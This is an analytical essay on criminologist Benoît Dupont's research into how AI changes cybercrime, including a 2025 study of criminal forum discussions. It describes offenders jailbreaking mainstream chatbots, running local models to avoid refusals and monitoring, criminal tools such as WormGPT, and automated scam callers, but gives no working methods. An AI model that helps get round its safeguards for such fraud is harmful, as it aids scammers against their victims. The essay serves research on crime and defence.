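# Benoît Dupont on how far AI changes cybercrime

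## What Dupont expected AI to do for criminals, 2018 to 2024

Benoît Dupont is a criminologist at the Université de Montréal, where he holds the Canada Research Chair in Cyber-Resilience. He studies online fraud and its victims, and how hackers organise themselves and choose their leaders. Since 2018 he has also written, mostly with co-authors, about what artificial intelligence does for online criminals.

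The main question in that work is how large a change to expect. AI might bring a step change, with new kinds of crime and offenders who previously lacked the necessary skill. Or it might bring an incremental shift, making familiar crimes cheaper to commit and more convincing to victims. The two can overlap, since a fraud that becomes a hundred times cheaper may reach people who were not worth defrauding before.

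Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than breaking into machines, to obtain money, passwords or access. Its most common form, phishing, uses messages that seem to come from a bank, an employer or another trusted sender. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or sound that imitates a real person. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and writes prose and computer code on request. Companies build safeguards into these products so that they refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaking means getting around those safeguards. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, describes fraudsters jailbreaking commercial AI products to produce fake websites that collect personal information. Offenders can also buy criminal AI tools, such as WormGPT or FraudGPT, which their sellers offer for illegal use. They discuss these techniques and products on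 cybercrime forums, online boards where offenders trade tools, services and advice. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed forum conversations from 2025, but Dupont had no such material for his earlier texts.

### The 2018 report

Dupont wrote the earliest of these texts, *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice*, with Yuan Stevens, Hannes Westermann and Michael Joyce for the Korean Institute of Criminology. It dates from December 2018, almost four years before the release of ChatGPT. Most of it concerns police and courts, and only the third chapter deals with offenders. Dupont and his co-authors warned that this chapter was more speculative than the rest. Criminal use of AI was still rare, or had not reached a scale that would attract notice, and they wrote that there is "always a large gap between what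 is possible and what is probable".

They began by arguing that, by 2018, offenders could get the data, software and hardware needed to build a machine-learning system. Large technology companies guarded their own data, but anyone could download public datasets or scrape social media profiles, and criminal marketplaces sold stolen data. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people check whether a breach has exposed their details, already listed almost 6 billion leaked accounts. Researchers published their methods openly, and the leading programming frameworks were free. Machine learning was still hard to learn, even for trained engineers, but a criminal group could hire an expert. The graphics processors used to train models cost several hundred dollars, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out servers to people who needed more computing power.

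This account is dated in one respect. It assumes that an offender would build an AI system by collecting data, choosing a framework and training a model. LLMs have since made most of that work unnecessary for anyone who wants a persuasive email or a piece of code. The obstacle is now more often the safeguards on a finished product, so jailbreaking, which the 2018 chapter doesn't discuss, has become important.

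The authors took their classification of threats from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a forecasting report from researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. It has three classes:

- Existing crimes expand, because a machine can do work that used to take up a person's time, and can do it to thousands of victims at once.
- New crimes appear, because AI can imitate the voice or face of a particular person.
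- Some crimes change in nature, becoming better targeted, more effective and harder to trace. The authors call these hybrid threats in their summary.

Expansion alone would be an incremental change, while imitation comes closest to a step change. Hybrid threats could be either, depending on how much targeting improves. Dupont and his co-authors did not rank the classes or assign them probabilities, so the chapter is hard to score as a forecast.

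### Phishing, voices, faces and software flaws

The reasoning is clearest for phishing. An ordinary phisher sends the same message to many people and accepts that few will respond. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to the target, works much better, but somebody has to research each target and write a credible message, so offenders reserve it for valuable victims. In 2018, Dupont and his co-authors thought AI might remove this trade-off. A system could crawl many people's social media accounts, build a profile of each person, write or select a message to suit, and learn from the click rates which messages worked.

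As evidence, they cited an experiment that John Seymour and Philip Tully presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2016. Seymour and Tully used a machine-learning program to work out what Twitter users were interested in, write each of them a message containing a link, and send it when that user was most active. Between 33% and 66% of the targets clicked, compared with the 5% to 14% that mass phishing usually achieves. However, the mass phishing figure is a general benchmark, not the result of a control group, and mass phishing mostly travels by email, so part of the difference may come from the medium. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that the target gave up a password.

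Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone. The authors cited an average loss of $720 per victim of phone scams in 2017. These frauds need preparation and a convincing caller, and every call takes time, which limits the number of victims. Google had by then demonstrated Duplex, a system that rang restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings without the staff noticing they were talking to a machine. The authors reasoned that a criminal equivalent might be worth running even if it were less persuasive than a skilled human, because it could call thousands of people a day. Their one example from actual crime came from the security journalist Brian Krebs, who had described a call from a supposed credit alert service in which a realistic automated voice answered simple questions and a human took over when the questions became more complicated.

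Those uses would expand existing attacks, but Dupont and his co-authors described copying a specific person's voice as a way to carry out new ones. Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, let users create a synthetic version of their own voice from a few recorded sentences. An offender could train such a system on somebody else's publicly available videos, then use the synthetic voice to send messages to that person's friends and relatives. Within months, in March 2019, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and persuaded the head of a British energy subsidiary to transfer $243,000, as Hayward and Maas (2021) recount in *Artificial intelligence and crime*. This case shows that the method can succeed, but not how many offenders would use it.

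Dupont and his co-authors had less need to speculate about deepfake video, because people were already making it. In early 2018 a Reddit user released FakeApp, a free program that people downloaded more than 100,000 times. They supplied pictures of one person and a video of another, and a neural network learned the first person's face and rendered it onto the second person's body with matching expressions. Some people put the actor Nicolas Cage into films in which he had never appeared. Many more made pornographic videos of film stars, and some tried to do the same with friends and former partners. Special effects studios could already forge a video at great expense, but the authors were struck that one capable programmer could now package the technique for people with very little expertise. The 2018 chapter comes closest to documenting new offenders in this discussion of FakeApp. The authors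 also worried that people caught on camera could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

Few deepfakes were used for fraud at that stage. Hayward and Maas cite a 2019 count of 14,600 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were non-consensual pornography.

The last of the four cases is vulnerability discovery, the search for flaws in software that would let an intruder in. Researchers and attackers use the same methods: studying the code, attempting a break-in as an outsider would, or fuzzing, which means feeding a program billions of random inputs to see when it fails. Fuzzing was hard to set up, and the authors expected AI to make it easier by learning what form of data a program relies on and generating faulty data automatically. Researchers at Microsoft had shown in 2017 that neural networks could make the technique simpler and more efficient. If that continued, more people would be able to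 look for flaws, and they would find more. The authors also cited two other systems, both built by researchers. One guessed passwords after training on millions of leaked ones, and the other altered malicious software until antivirus programs no longer detected it.

They thought automating what comes after a break-in was "more far-fetched", though possible in part. At that stage, the intruder moves through a network, decides which data are worth stealing and hides the traces. This judgement is now out of date. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette cite a 2025 analysis by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, of state-sponsored hackers who used AI agents to attack targets and extract data.

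The authors ended the chapter by repeating that their assessment was largely speculative. Their one confident claim was that criminal groups had been quick to adopt new technologies when there was money in it. They cited no evidence for this, and Dupont's later research complicates it considerably. They proposed public education and AI systems trained to detect forgeries as remedies, an early hint of what he later called co-evolution between offenders and defenders.

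### The 2024 briefing note

*La sécurité de l'IA* (Jasic and Dupont, 2024) is a short briefing note in French for organisations that were introducing AI. Dupont wrote it with Layla Jasic, then a doctoral student in criminology. Most of the note compares security guidance from Google, the British National Cyber Security Centre and five other bodies. Jasic and Dupont gave little more than a page to criminal uses of AI, but their conclusion was firmer than anything in the 2018 chapter. They accepted that AI might allow crimes that had been impossible until then, but thought it reasonable to believe that offenders would use it mainly to amplify common ones such as phishing, online fraud and data theft.

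As in 2018, the mechanism is that AI lets an offender personalise messages that would otherwise be generic. To show how much this helps, Jasic and Dupont wrote that personalised attacks are up to four times more likely to succeed than untargeted ones. They took the figure from Hayward and Maas, who had taken it from *Social Phishing* by Jagatic and colleagues (2007), which reported an experiment from 2005.

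In that experiment, Jagatic and colleagues used simple programs to collect information from social network sites about who was friends with whom at Indiana University. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend and linked to a website outside the university that asked for their university password. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. Valid credentials were entered by 72% of the students who received the email from a supposed friend, 4.5 times the 16% in the control group.

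The experiment measured the effect of a familiar name in the sender's line, since the text was the same for both groups. It supports the idea that context makes people careless, and it is a stricter test than counting clicks because the students gave up their passwords. No AI wrote any of these messages, so the experiment cannot show how well a machine personalises a message or whether offenders would use one to do so.

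Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. They sent emails to 101 people recruited around universities. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 12%, compared with 54% both for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and for emails that AI had researched and written without help. Personalisation again multiplied the response by 4.5. AI’s advantage over the experts was its lower cost, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The participants had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, which may have raised all the figures.

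In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) studied 7,700 participants, starting with only each person's email address. According to a summary by the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate and cost about three US cents each. Given the size of the study, a factor of three is probably a better guide than a factor of four or more. Either way, the results support the 2024 verdict on phishing, since the crime is the same as before and the labour has become very cheap. They also support the 2018 argument about the trade-off between scale and personal attention, at least regarding what AI can do.

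Jasic and Dupont made an exception for deepfakes. They wrote that synthetic images and voices permit frauds that would be practically impossible without AI, such as posing as a company executive or a family member to obtain a payment. This seems right for live impersonation in a voice the victim knows, but swindlers could already pose as somebody's boss in a letter or an email without AI. Jasic and Dupont also mentioned the danger that an intruder might add false entries to a patient's medical file or delete vital ones.

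Jasic and Dupont cautioned that it was still difficult to know which of these crimes would become common, how far they would spread and how much risk each would pose. For this, too, they cited Hayward and Maas, who had written their article in 2020. Every source they cited on AI as a criminal's tool appeared between 2020 and 2022. ChatGPT had been available for about a year and a half when the note came out, but the note's evidence on offenders' use of AI hardly reflects that.

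Both texts treat personalised deception as the central danger and the imitation of a known person as the newest element. Part of this agreement comes from shared sources, since Hayward and Maas also built on Brundage and colleagues, so it should not count as two independent forecasts. The texts differ mainly in emphasis. In 2018 Dupont and his co-authors gave similar weight to expanded, new and hybrid crimes, and concluded that AI "significantly changes the kinds and the amount of harm" that computer users face. The 2024 note presents AI mainly as amplifying existing crimes, with new kinds of crime as the exception. It also leaves automated searches for software flaws, which filled several pages in 2018, out of its account of AI as a criminal tool. Both texts discuss attacks on AI systems themselves, for instance by corrupting their training data.

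For both texts, Dupont and his co-authors reviewed published experiments, product demonstrations and press reports. They did not interview offenders or study their conversations, so the shift should not be read as a response to what offenders had been doing. FakeApp and the call that Krebs described are about the closest either text comes to showing people misusing AI.

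## What offenders said about AI on cybercrime forums in 2025

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont could finally read what people on criminal forums write to each other. He wrote the paper with Chad Whelan, of Deakin University in Australia, and Serge-Olivier Paquette, who works for Flare Systems, the Canadian company that supplied the data. It came out in February 2026 as a manuscript submitted to *Global Crime*, and the journal does not seem to have published it yet. The three researchers studied only what they call Type 1 risk, harm from people who deliberately misuse AI. They asked how offenders judge AI tools, which ones they can get, and what holds them back from using them.

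### How the authors chose the threads

Flare monitors cybercrime forums, illicit marketplaces and Telegram channels. By November 2025 it was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. The forums range from beginners' boards to XSS, Exploit.in and RAMP, which admit members by invitation or after vetting.

The researchers searched this archive with ThreatFlow, a Flare tool that uses generative AI to answer questions in ordinary language. They asked "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" and got 12,707 threads from 1 January to 31 July 2025. After reviewing a machine-written summary of each thread, they kept 163, in which 1,661 people had posted 2,264 messages on 21 forums. Another Flare tool translated posts from Russian, Chinese and other languages. The researchers did the coding and analysis by hand.

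They attribute most of the reduction to three exclusion rules. They left out threads on automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like bait for gullible offenders, and posts that only listed free AI tools, sometimes 500 at a time. They also left out threads on making pornography or non-consensual intimate images, because these came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to the question. They do not report how many threads each rule removed.

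The sample's most consequential omission is sexual images, which people with little skill have used AI to make since FakeApp was released in 2018. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, the security company Trend Micro's review of the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe "nudifying" apps that cost little or nothing and blackmailers who threaten victims with fabricated pictures. Without threads about such images, the sample can show how AI spreads among people who steal money and data, but it probably makes AI look more like a specialist's tool than it is.

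The 163 threads are 1.3% of the 12,707, a figure that mainly reflects how strict the filtering was. The 12,707 threads came from a search for talk about AI, so they are not a cross-section of forum traffic. The study also mentions a starting pool of 692,333 posts, of which its 2,264 messages make up 0.3%. It is unclear what that pool covers. Dupont (2025) put the platform's intake at about 45,000 forum posts a day in *La coévolution*, a set of slides from March of that year, and that rate would come to more than nine million posts in seven months. No ratio of this kind would measure how many offenders use AI, because an offender who polishes a phishing email with ChatGPT has no reason to start a thread about it, and somebody who posts about AI may never have committed a crime with it.

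The search may also have missed relevant threads. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that an automated tool can misread slang, especially in languages other than English. In the tool's defence, they cite *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated Flare's system and reported an average accuracy of 96.23% and an average precision of 90%.

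That evaluation tested how well a model labels conversations it is given, so it gives little evidence about whether a search finds every thread on a subject. Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues selected more than 700 daily conversations from XSS, Exploit.in and RAMP. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarise them and extract ten variables, such as whether somebody was selling something, and two coders checked the results. None of the variables concerned AI.

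Accuracy can also be high even when a system misses every case, if the thing sought is rare. In an example from Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues, eight of 500 messages mention a particular kind of software flaw. A system that always answers "no" is right 98.4% of the time but finds none of the eight. Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, is closer to what the forum study needed, but Dupont and colleagues do not quote it. Recall averaged 88.2% but fell to 67.6% for threats to critical infrastructure, partly because that category is hard to define, and "malicious uses" of AI is hardly clearer.

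Three of the six people who wrote the favorable evaluation of Flare's search tool work for the company. One of them is Paquette, whom Flare lists as its chief product officer and who also co-wrote the forum study. Flare has an obvious interest in showing that its tools work. It is harder to see how this would have skewed the findings about AI, since a security company would gain more from an alarming result than from the forum study's cautious one.

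### Who was posting

The sample leans towards established forums. Five forums supplied 135 of the 163 threads: XSS (49), BreachForums (27), Dread (26), Exploit.in (24) and darknet_army (9). XSS and Exploit.in, which the authors count among the elite communities, account for 45% of all threads. The 21 forums in the sample do not include HackForums, a beginners' board that Flare covers. The authors also did not use Telegram, although Flare collects messages from more than 87,000 channels there and sellers of criminal AI tools do business on it.

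Even so, Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level of 39.9% of the threads as low, meaning that nobody showed any knowledge beyond ordinary use of a chatbot. In another 28.2%, participants could discuss the strengths and faults of particular features and suggest solutions. The remaining 31.9% involved people who seemed able to design and run AI systems themselves. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is subjective, and they give no figure for agreement between coders. They rated threads rather than individuals, so one expert answering a dozen novices could move a thread into a higher category.

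The 1,661 contributors wrote an average of only 1.4 messages each. The totals imply that at least 1,058 of them posted just once, so the study records only a passing remark from most of them.

Some of the people discussing AI on these forums were probably not offenders. Police and security companies watch the forums, and their analysts have to post regularly under false identities to keep their access. An analyst who asks whether a new criminal chatbot is any good looks the same as a prospective buyer, which may inflate the apparent interest in such products. Offenders who have found a profitable use for AI, on the other hand, have good reason to keep quiet about it, because competitors could copy the idea and investigators could read about it. Dupont and colleagues raise both problems but cannot measure either, so the threads are better evidence of what was common knowledge on the forums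 than of what the most capable groups were doing.

### What they discussed

The researchers took their sixteen codes mostly from the stages in Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread and partly from patterns they noticed as they read. They grouped the codes into six themes.

| Theme | Share of codings | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of legitimate AI | 24.4% | Jailbreaking (12.8%), using mainstream LLMs for crime (8.8%), hacked accounts (2.8%) |
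| Market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% | Commercial products (16.4%), development services (4.0%), open-source tools (1.6%), requests for help (0.8%) |
| Concerns | 17.6% | Scepticism (8.8%), harm to the community (4.8%), operational security (3.2%), defiance (0.8%) |
| Criminal innovation | 15.2% | New uses and adaptations |
| Curiosity | 12.0% | Curiosity (8.8%), general discussion (3.2%) |
| Learning | 8.0% | Tutorials (5.6%), acquiring skills (2.4%) |

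These figures are shares of codings, although Dupont and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of conversations. The six add up to exactly 100%, even though a single thread can raise several topics. All sixteen topic figures are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 codings in total, or about three for every two threads. Concerns would then account for 44 codings and may have come up in as many as 27% of the threads. Operational security, the precautions offenders take to avoid being identified, arrested or robbed, would account for only eight codings, and defiance, the flat rejection of AI, for only two.

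The authors counted curiosity and learning but chose not to discuss them, partly because they came up less often. Together they make up a fifth of the codings, and the tutorials in particular might have shown whether AI was helping beginners learn new skills.

Dupont presented results from a 47-item pilot in his March 2025 slides. Commercial criminal LLMs were the largest category at 19%, followed by jailbreaking and curiosity at 12% each, and misuse of mainstream LLMs and criminal innovation at 10% each. Jailbreaking, misuse and hacked accounts (6%) add up to 28% for mainstream products, which puts them ahead of criminal ones in the pilot as well. This is weak confirmation because the two samples probably overlap. In the slides, operational security (4%) meant using AI to defeat forensic linguistics, which identifies authors by their writing style. In the later paper, it was mainly a fear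 of surveillance.

### Mainstream products

Legal AI products came up in 61 threads. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Llama and Google's Gemini in six each. Dupont and colleagues contrast this with surveys of technology workers, who tend to prefer products from large companies such as Microsoft and Google.

Offenders liked models such as DeepSeek because they could run them on their own computers, where they expected fewer refusals and no company could read their requests. Other posters replied that a model running on a gaming computer was far too weak for serious work. Offenders had to choose between a capable product that refused some requests and kept records, and a more private one that did the job less well. This helps explain why jailbreaking was among the most frequent topics. The balance has probably changed since, because it depends on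 how good the downloadable models are. Some of the interest may also have been novelty, since DeepSeek's R1 model was new in January 2025.

A few sellers offered another cheap way to get a capable model. One advertised Google accounts for $80 each that came with a subscription worth $250 a month.

### WormGPT and its imitators

The authors counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads. WormGPT appeared in 13 threads, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight. ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT had three mentions each, and the other 21 products only one or two.

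WormGPT was already two years old by 2025. Krebs on Security (2023), Brian Krebs's news site, traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who sold licences on HackForums for between 500 and 5,000 euros. He had promoted it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff" and said that roughly 200 customers had paid. He conceded that it was no different from other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT, apart from what he called a big dataset. By August 2023 he was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see the product as uncensored but not criminal.

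After the product ended, Ciancaglini and Sancho found numerous Telegram channels and chatbots still using its name, and thought it very unlikely that any were connected with the original. They also examined Xanthorox, a newer service that costs $300 a month and is advertised as running its own uncensored model. Their evidence suggested that it was passing requests to one or more mainstream models from providers such as Google. They found no competitive model built by criminals, and argued that this was because it is much cheaper to jailbreak a product on which a legitimate company has already spent billions.

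Many forum members had reached a similar view. One Dread user warned others that FraudGPT, MalGPT and WormGPT were scams. A member of XSS had searched for DarkGPT without success, and another replied that it sounded like marketing to attract newcomers. When somebody announced Nytheon AI, a reader asked which model it used and pointed out that the site was down. The Dread user got one detail wrong, describing the original WormGPT as a go-between that sent requests to ChatGPT. Its maker had told Krebs that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model.

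Given these exchanges, the number of product names is a poor guide to what offenders can do. Twenty-seven brands may be only a handful of working services, several of which resell access to the same commercial models. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports Dupont's suggestion that researchers track how many illicit products claim to use AI, since sellers have good reason to advertise it. He added that "advertising does not mean adoption". That caution also applies to the article's headline, because the study observed talk about AI, not offenders' daily work.

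Developers who said they had built AI systems for legitimate companies also advertised their skills, offering to adapt models for criminal projects or host them for people without the hardware. One customer was willing to pay $120 an hour for help setting up a model. In 2018 Dupont and his co-authors had supposed that a criminal group could hire an expert to build an AI system. Such experts were advertising in 2025, though mostly to adapt existing models.

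### Where AI seemed useful

The most inventive proposals concerned fraud. Forum members discussed rehearsing a deception against a particular organisation with a chatbot playing the target. They wanted AI assistants for scam call centres that would suggest arguments to the caller in real time, or talk to the victim directly in a synthetic voice with a local accent. Others proposed spam that varies its wording to get past filters, and AI agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims without supervision.

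One seller on Exploit.in advertised an automated caller for bank and cryptocurrency fraud and offered to adapt it to the customer's country and language. A Dread member was building something similar and planned to give it away. He said it could already answer a victim who asked how to know the call was not a scam, but he was asking for advice on making it respond faster. Dupont and his co-authors had imagined such a machine in 2018. The posts do not show whether anyone had been defrauded with either caller.

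Members of the more selective forums were also interested in AI. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in asked for a section on AI, with one complaining that they were "lagging behind", and the administrators created it.

Posters thought much less of AI as a programmer. They complained that it produced faulty or unsafe code, invented functions that did not exist and lost track of complex tasks. One compared using it to "handing a toddler a power tool". A Dread member was more balanced, saying that AI had made scripts and phishing emails somewhat easier to produce, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge and the people who had succeeded with AI-written malware already knew their craft. Some disagreed, including another member who claimed to have produced several remote-access programs and tools for emptying cryptocurrency wallets with DeepSeek. These judgements concern the models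 of early 2025. AI has since become much better at writing software, so they are more out of date than the comments on fraud.

Dupont told Help Net Security that he expected AI to help scams sooner and more systematically than malware. He argued that organisations increasingly have defensive AI while individuals have little, and that the profits from scams are easier to reach. He called this a "very uncertain assessment". Rapid7's mid-2026 report on the market, *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, is broadly consistent with it. The security company found that attackers were using AI to speed up routine tasks such as drafting phishing messages, and had not taken up fully autonomous hacking systems as expected.

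### Surveillance, poor posts and lost work

Experienced members warned that AI companies could read what users typed. Dupont and colleagues report a consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated actively with the police. One XSS member told others to treat every new chat as if they had been called into an investigator's office. AI services sold by criminals seemed no safer to members, since the police might be running them as traps or the seller might have built in a way to take whatever the customer stole. A member of Exploit.in objected that the buyer of an expensive phone-fraud system could do all the work of deceiving victims while the victims' passwords went straight to the developer. The topic was coded only about eight times, so the consensus is only among the few members who raised it.

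Members also complained that others were posting chatbot answers and that the quality of information was falling. One of the two complaints quoted in the paper dates from September 2024, before the sampling period began. A seller of networking software promoted his product by assuring buyers that it was not AI-generated.

Some of the scepticism may have been self-protection. The Dread member who thought good malware still needed an expert also wondered whether AI was already better than most of his peers, and admitted, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". A French-speaking offender described AI as a huge time saver for someone with experience, but was frightened by the thought of a beginner who could barely code having the same tools. The same Dread member is quoted on malware, fraudulent products and lost work, so those quotes do not corroborate one another. His admission still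 helps in interpreting the rest of the material, because malware writers have a motive to belittle AI and sellers of criminal chatbots have a motive to exaggerate it.

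## Why Dupont thinks criminals adopt AI slowly

The forum threads contain plenty of both interest in AI and doubt about it. Dupont's explanation for the doubt begins with his earlier theory about cybercrime in general. In *The Governance of Cybercrime*, Dupont (2024) describes an ecosystem of three communities: the technology industry, offenders, and a security community that includes companies and civil society groups as well as the police. They compete, cooperate and prey on one another, so a change in one community provokes changes in the others. In his March 2025 slides, Dupont defined this co-evolution as the mutual adaptation of groups that depend on each other and keep interacting. He added that it is much faster than evolution in nature because people innovate.

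Dupont describes three forms of co-evolution in *Cybercriminalité* (2024), a book on the same theory. Offenders co-evolve opportunistically when they exploit the security community's own work, defensively when they learn to escape detection, and strategically when they improve their results as conditions change. His slides include two examples of the opportunistic form. Offenders reused EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. The operators of Angler, a criminal kit for infecting computers, reused material leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments.

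Dupont links this behaviour to a law of least effort, which he contrasts with the constant innovation usually attributed to cybercriminals. He also repeats his 2018 warning that observers confuse the possible with the probable. Even if AI can break into a network, an offender may not bother with it when an easier way in works just as well. He argues in the book that easy ways in are plentiful because competition pushes technology companies to neglect the security of their products.

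The principle of least effort partly corrects the 2018 chapter's claim that criminal groups adopt new technology quickly when there is money in it. But offenders who avoid effort can still move quickly when a tool is easy to use. They were using EternalBlue within weeks of its leak because someone else had already developed the exploit, and few criminal techniques take less effort than asking a chatbot for a fluent email. The principle helps predict which uses of AI will spread first, but it is a poor guide to how fast overall use will grow.

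### Rogers's theory of diffusion

Dupont and colleagues used Rogers's diffusion of innovations theory to study the pace of adoption. They thought social learning theory, criminology's usual account of learning, was too limited for this. It explains how people take up crime from their associates, but explains less about how techniques change among existing offenders.

Rogers divides an individual's decision about an innovation into five stages. In the knowledge stage, a person learns that the innovation exists and how it works. In the persuasion stage, they form an opinion of it, often by talking to peers. In the decision stage, they adopt or reject it, usually after a trial. Adopters start using it in the implementation stage. In the confirmation stage, they check whether it has brought the expected benefits and either keep it or drop it.

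Adopters often change an innovation to suit their own needs, which Rogers calls re-invention. Dupont and colleagues consider this especially important for AI. A language model is versatile, and offenders have to work out criminal uses for themselves because no legitimate company will do it for them. They give the example of an offender rehearsing a fraud with a chatbot that plays the target. Rogers associates re-invention with faster and wider adoption, so this part of the analysis is a reason to doubt that criminals will adopt AI slowly.

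Rogers sorts the members of a community by when they adopt an innovation. Innovators are the first 2.5%, followed by early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). He assumes that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divides it at the average date and at one or two standard deviations from it, so innovators adopt more than two standard deviations before the average. The cumulative number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Dupont and colleagues treat the percentages as indicative only. Because the percentages are shares of everyone who will eventually adopt, nobody can place a community precisely on the curve while adoption is still under way.

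### The case of an automated scam caller

How fast an innovation spreads depends partly on how people perceive its relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability. Dupont and colleagues list these five attributes without rating any product on them, but the automated caller that a seller advertised on Exploit.in in May 2025 is a good test case.

Relative advantage is the benefit over what people already use. The seller addressed readers who were tired of cold calling, or whose texts and emails were not getting victims to ring back, and promised a machine that would speak "exactly like a real person". It could ask victims for the one-time codes that banks send, transfer them to the buyer's call centre, or send them a link to a program that empties cryptocurrency wallets. Compatibility, the fit with adopters' needs and values, also looks good, since a fraud group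 could add the caller to an operation it already runs. Complexity would be low for the buyer because the seller promised to configure everything, but it is much higher for anyone building such a system. The Dread member working on a free version was renting a server with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

Trialability, the chance to experiment before committing, is weaker. The advertisement offered a custom-made system and mentioned no trial, whereas the Dread developer was willing to share recordings and trial calls. Observability, how easily others can see the results, is weaker still, because a customer who made money with the caller would have little reason to tell competitors. The Exploit.in member who suspected that a phone-fraud system sent stolen passwords to its developer also objected to its "insane" price and to its closed code, which a buyer could not inspect.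 That system may not have been the one advertised.

An ordinary chatbot is almost the opposite. Its advantage may be modest, but anyone can try it for free and judge the answer in a minute. Rogers's theory therefore suggests that specialised criminal products will sell slowly while criminals quickly and quietly adopt mainstream ones. Dupont and colleagues place all "malicious AI" on a single adoption curve, which hides this difference.

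### The verdict for early 2025

Dupont and colleagues concluded that offenders' use of AI "remained at the experimental curiosity stage in the first half of 2025". Expertise seemed confined to a small core of innovators and had not reached critical mass, the point at which adoption sustains itself. They based this partly on finding few relevant conversations in a very large archive. They also noted that the innovators were still arguing about basic choices, such as whether to use legal or criminal models, whether to rent computing power or run a model at home, and whether AI was better suited to fraud or to malware. By contrast, they cite measurable gains of about 10% a year from language models in legitimate software engineering.

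The disagreements are better evidence than the small number of threads, because that number depended heavily on the search and the exclusion rules. But people who use AI every day also disagree about which model to use and where to run it.

Forum threads also overrepresent the early stages of Rogers's five. People who have just heard of a tool ask about it in public, and people who are thinking of buying it ask for reviews. People who already use it have fewer questions and more to hide. Curiosity would therefore dominate the threads even if many members were well past it, and some said they were. When Exploit.in's members asked for an AI section in March 2025, one wrote that AI was "already an integral part of our work", and another that it had long been the main tool in their industry. They were lobbying for a new section and may have exaggerated, but their comments suggest that AI was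 no longer new to them.

Dupont's conclusion that criminals adopt AI slowly holds up well for purpose-built criminal AI, which forum members discussed openly and mostly distrusted, but it probably understates how many offenders used AI in any way. It is also based on the models of early 2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

### What slows adoption

Rogers's followers mostly studied fields such as farming and public health, where people who wanted an innovation to spread employed "change agents" to promote it. In crime, the police, security companies and AI developers want to prevent adoption. Dupont and colleagues therefore propose adding "change retardants" to the theory, meaning anything that discourages or delays adoption. Contradictory information can leave offenders unable to decide. Rumours can undermine the experts whom others would follow, and fear of arrest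 or betrayal limits cooperation. Well-publicised failures overshadow the expected benefits, and offenders' established security habits may rule out an untested tool.

The forums supplied examples of most of these, including contradictory advice on whether models run at home were any good. Dupont and colleagues add that criminal developers lack the investment and marketing that drive adoption in legitimate business. In *Cybercriminalité*, Dupont had described the underlying problem of trust. Offenders who know each other only online can cheat one another without fear of reprisal, and the remedies they borrow from legal platforms are fragile.

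Distrust has a weakness as an explanation for slow adoption of AI in particular, because it affects everything offenders sell to one another, including stolen passwords and ready-made phishing kits, and those markets have grown anyway. Offenders can also manage distrust. The customer who offered $120 an hour for help with an AI model, for example, wanted to pay through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done. Distrust probably explains the poor sales of unproven criminal chatbots better than it explains any reluctance to use AI at all.

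Fear of surveillance also seems to have changed how people used AI more than whether they used it, since forum members advised each other on using it more safely. The XSS member who compared a chat to an interview with an investigator then recommended removing confidential details, even folder names, from every question. Another member warned that the anonymity network Tor gives little protection to anyone logged in to an OpenAI account. Dupont and colleagues named the retardants but did not measure how much any of them delayed adoption.

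### Hype and the 80% claim

Dupont's view that criminals adopt AI slowly is also a response to the security industry. He and his colleagues accuse the industry of marketing through "fear, uncertainty and doubt", which scares customers into buying products they may not need, and they think researchers and journalists add to the exaggeration. Their main example is a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), whose title includes the disputed 80% figure. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that one of them co-founded.

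The paper came out in April 2025. That September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that AI had powered 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents and that this statistic "isn't theoretical". The article also described AI agents that ran whole campaigns, from reconnaissance to extortion. In the autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

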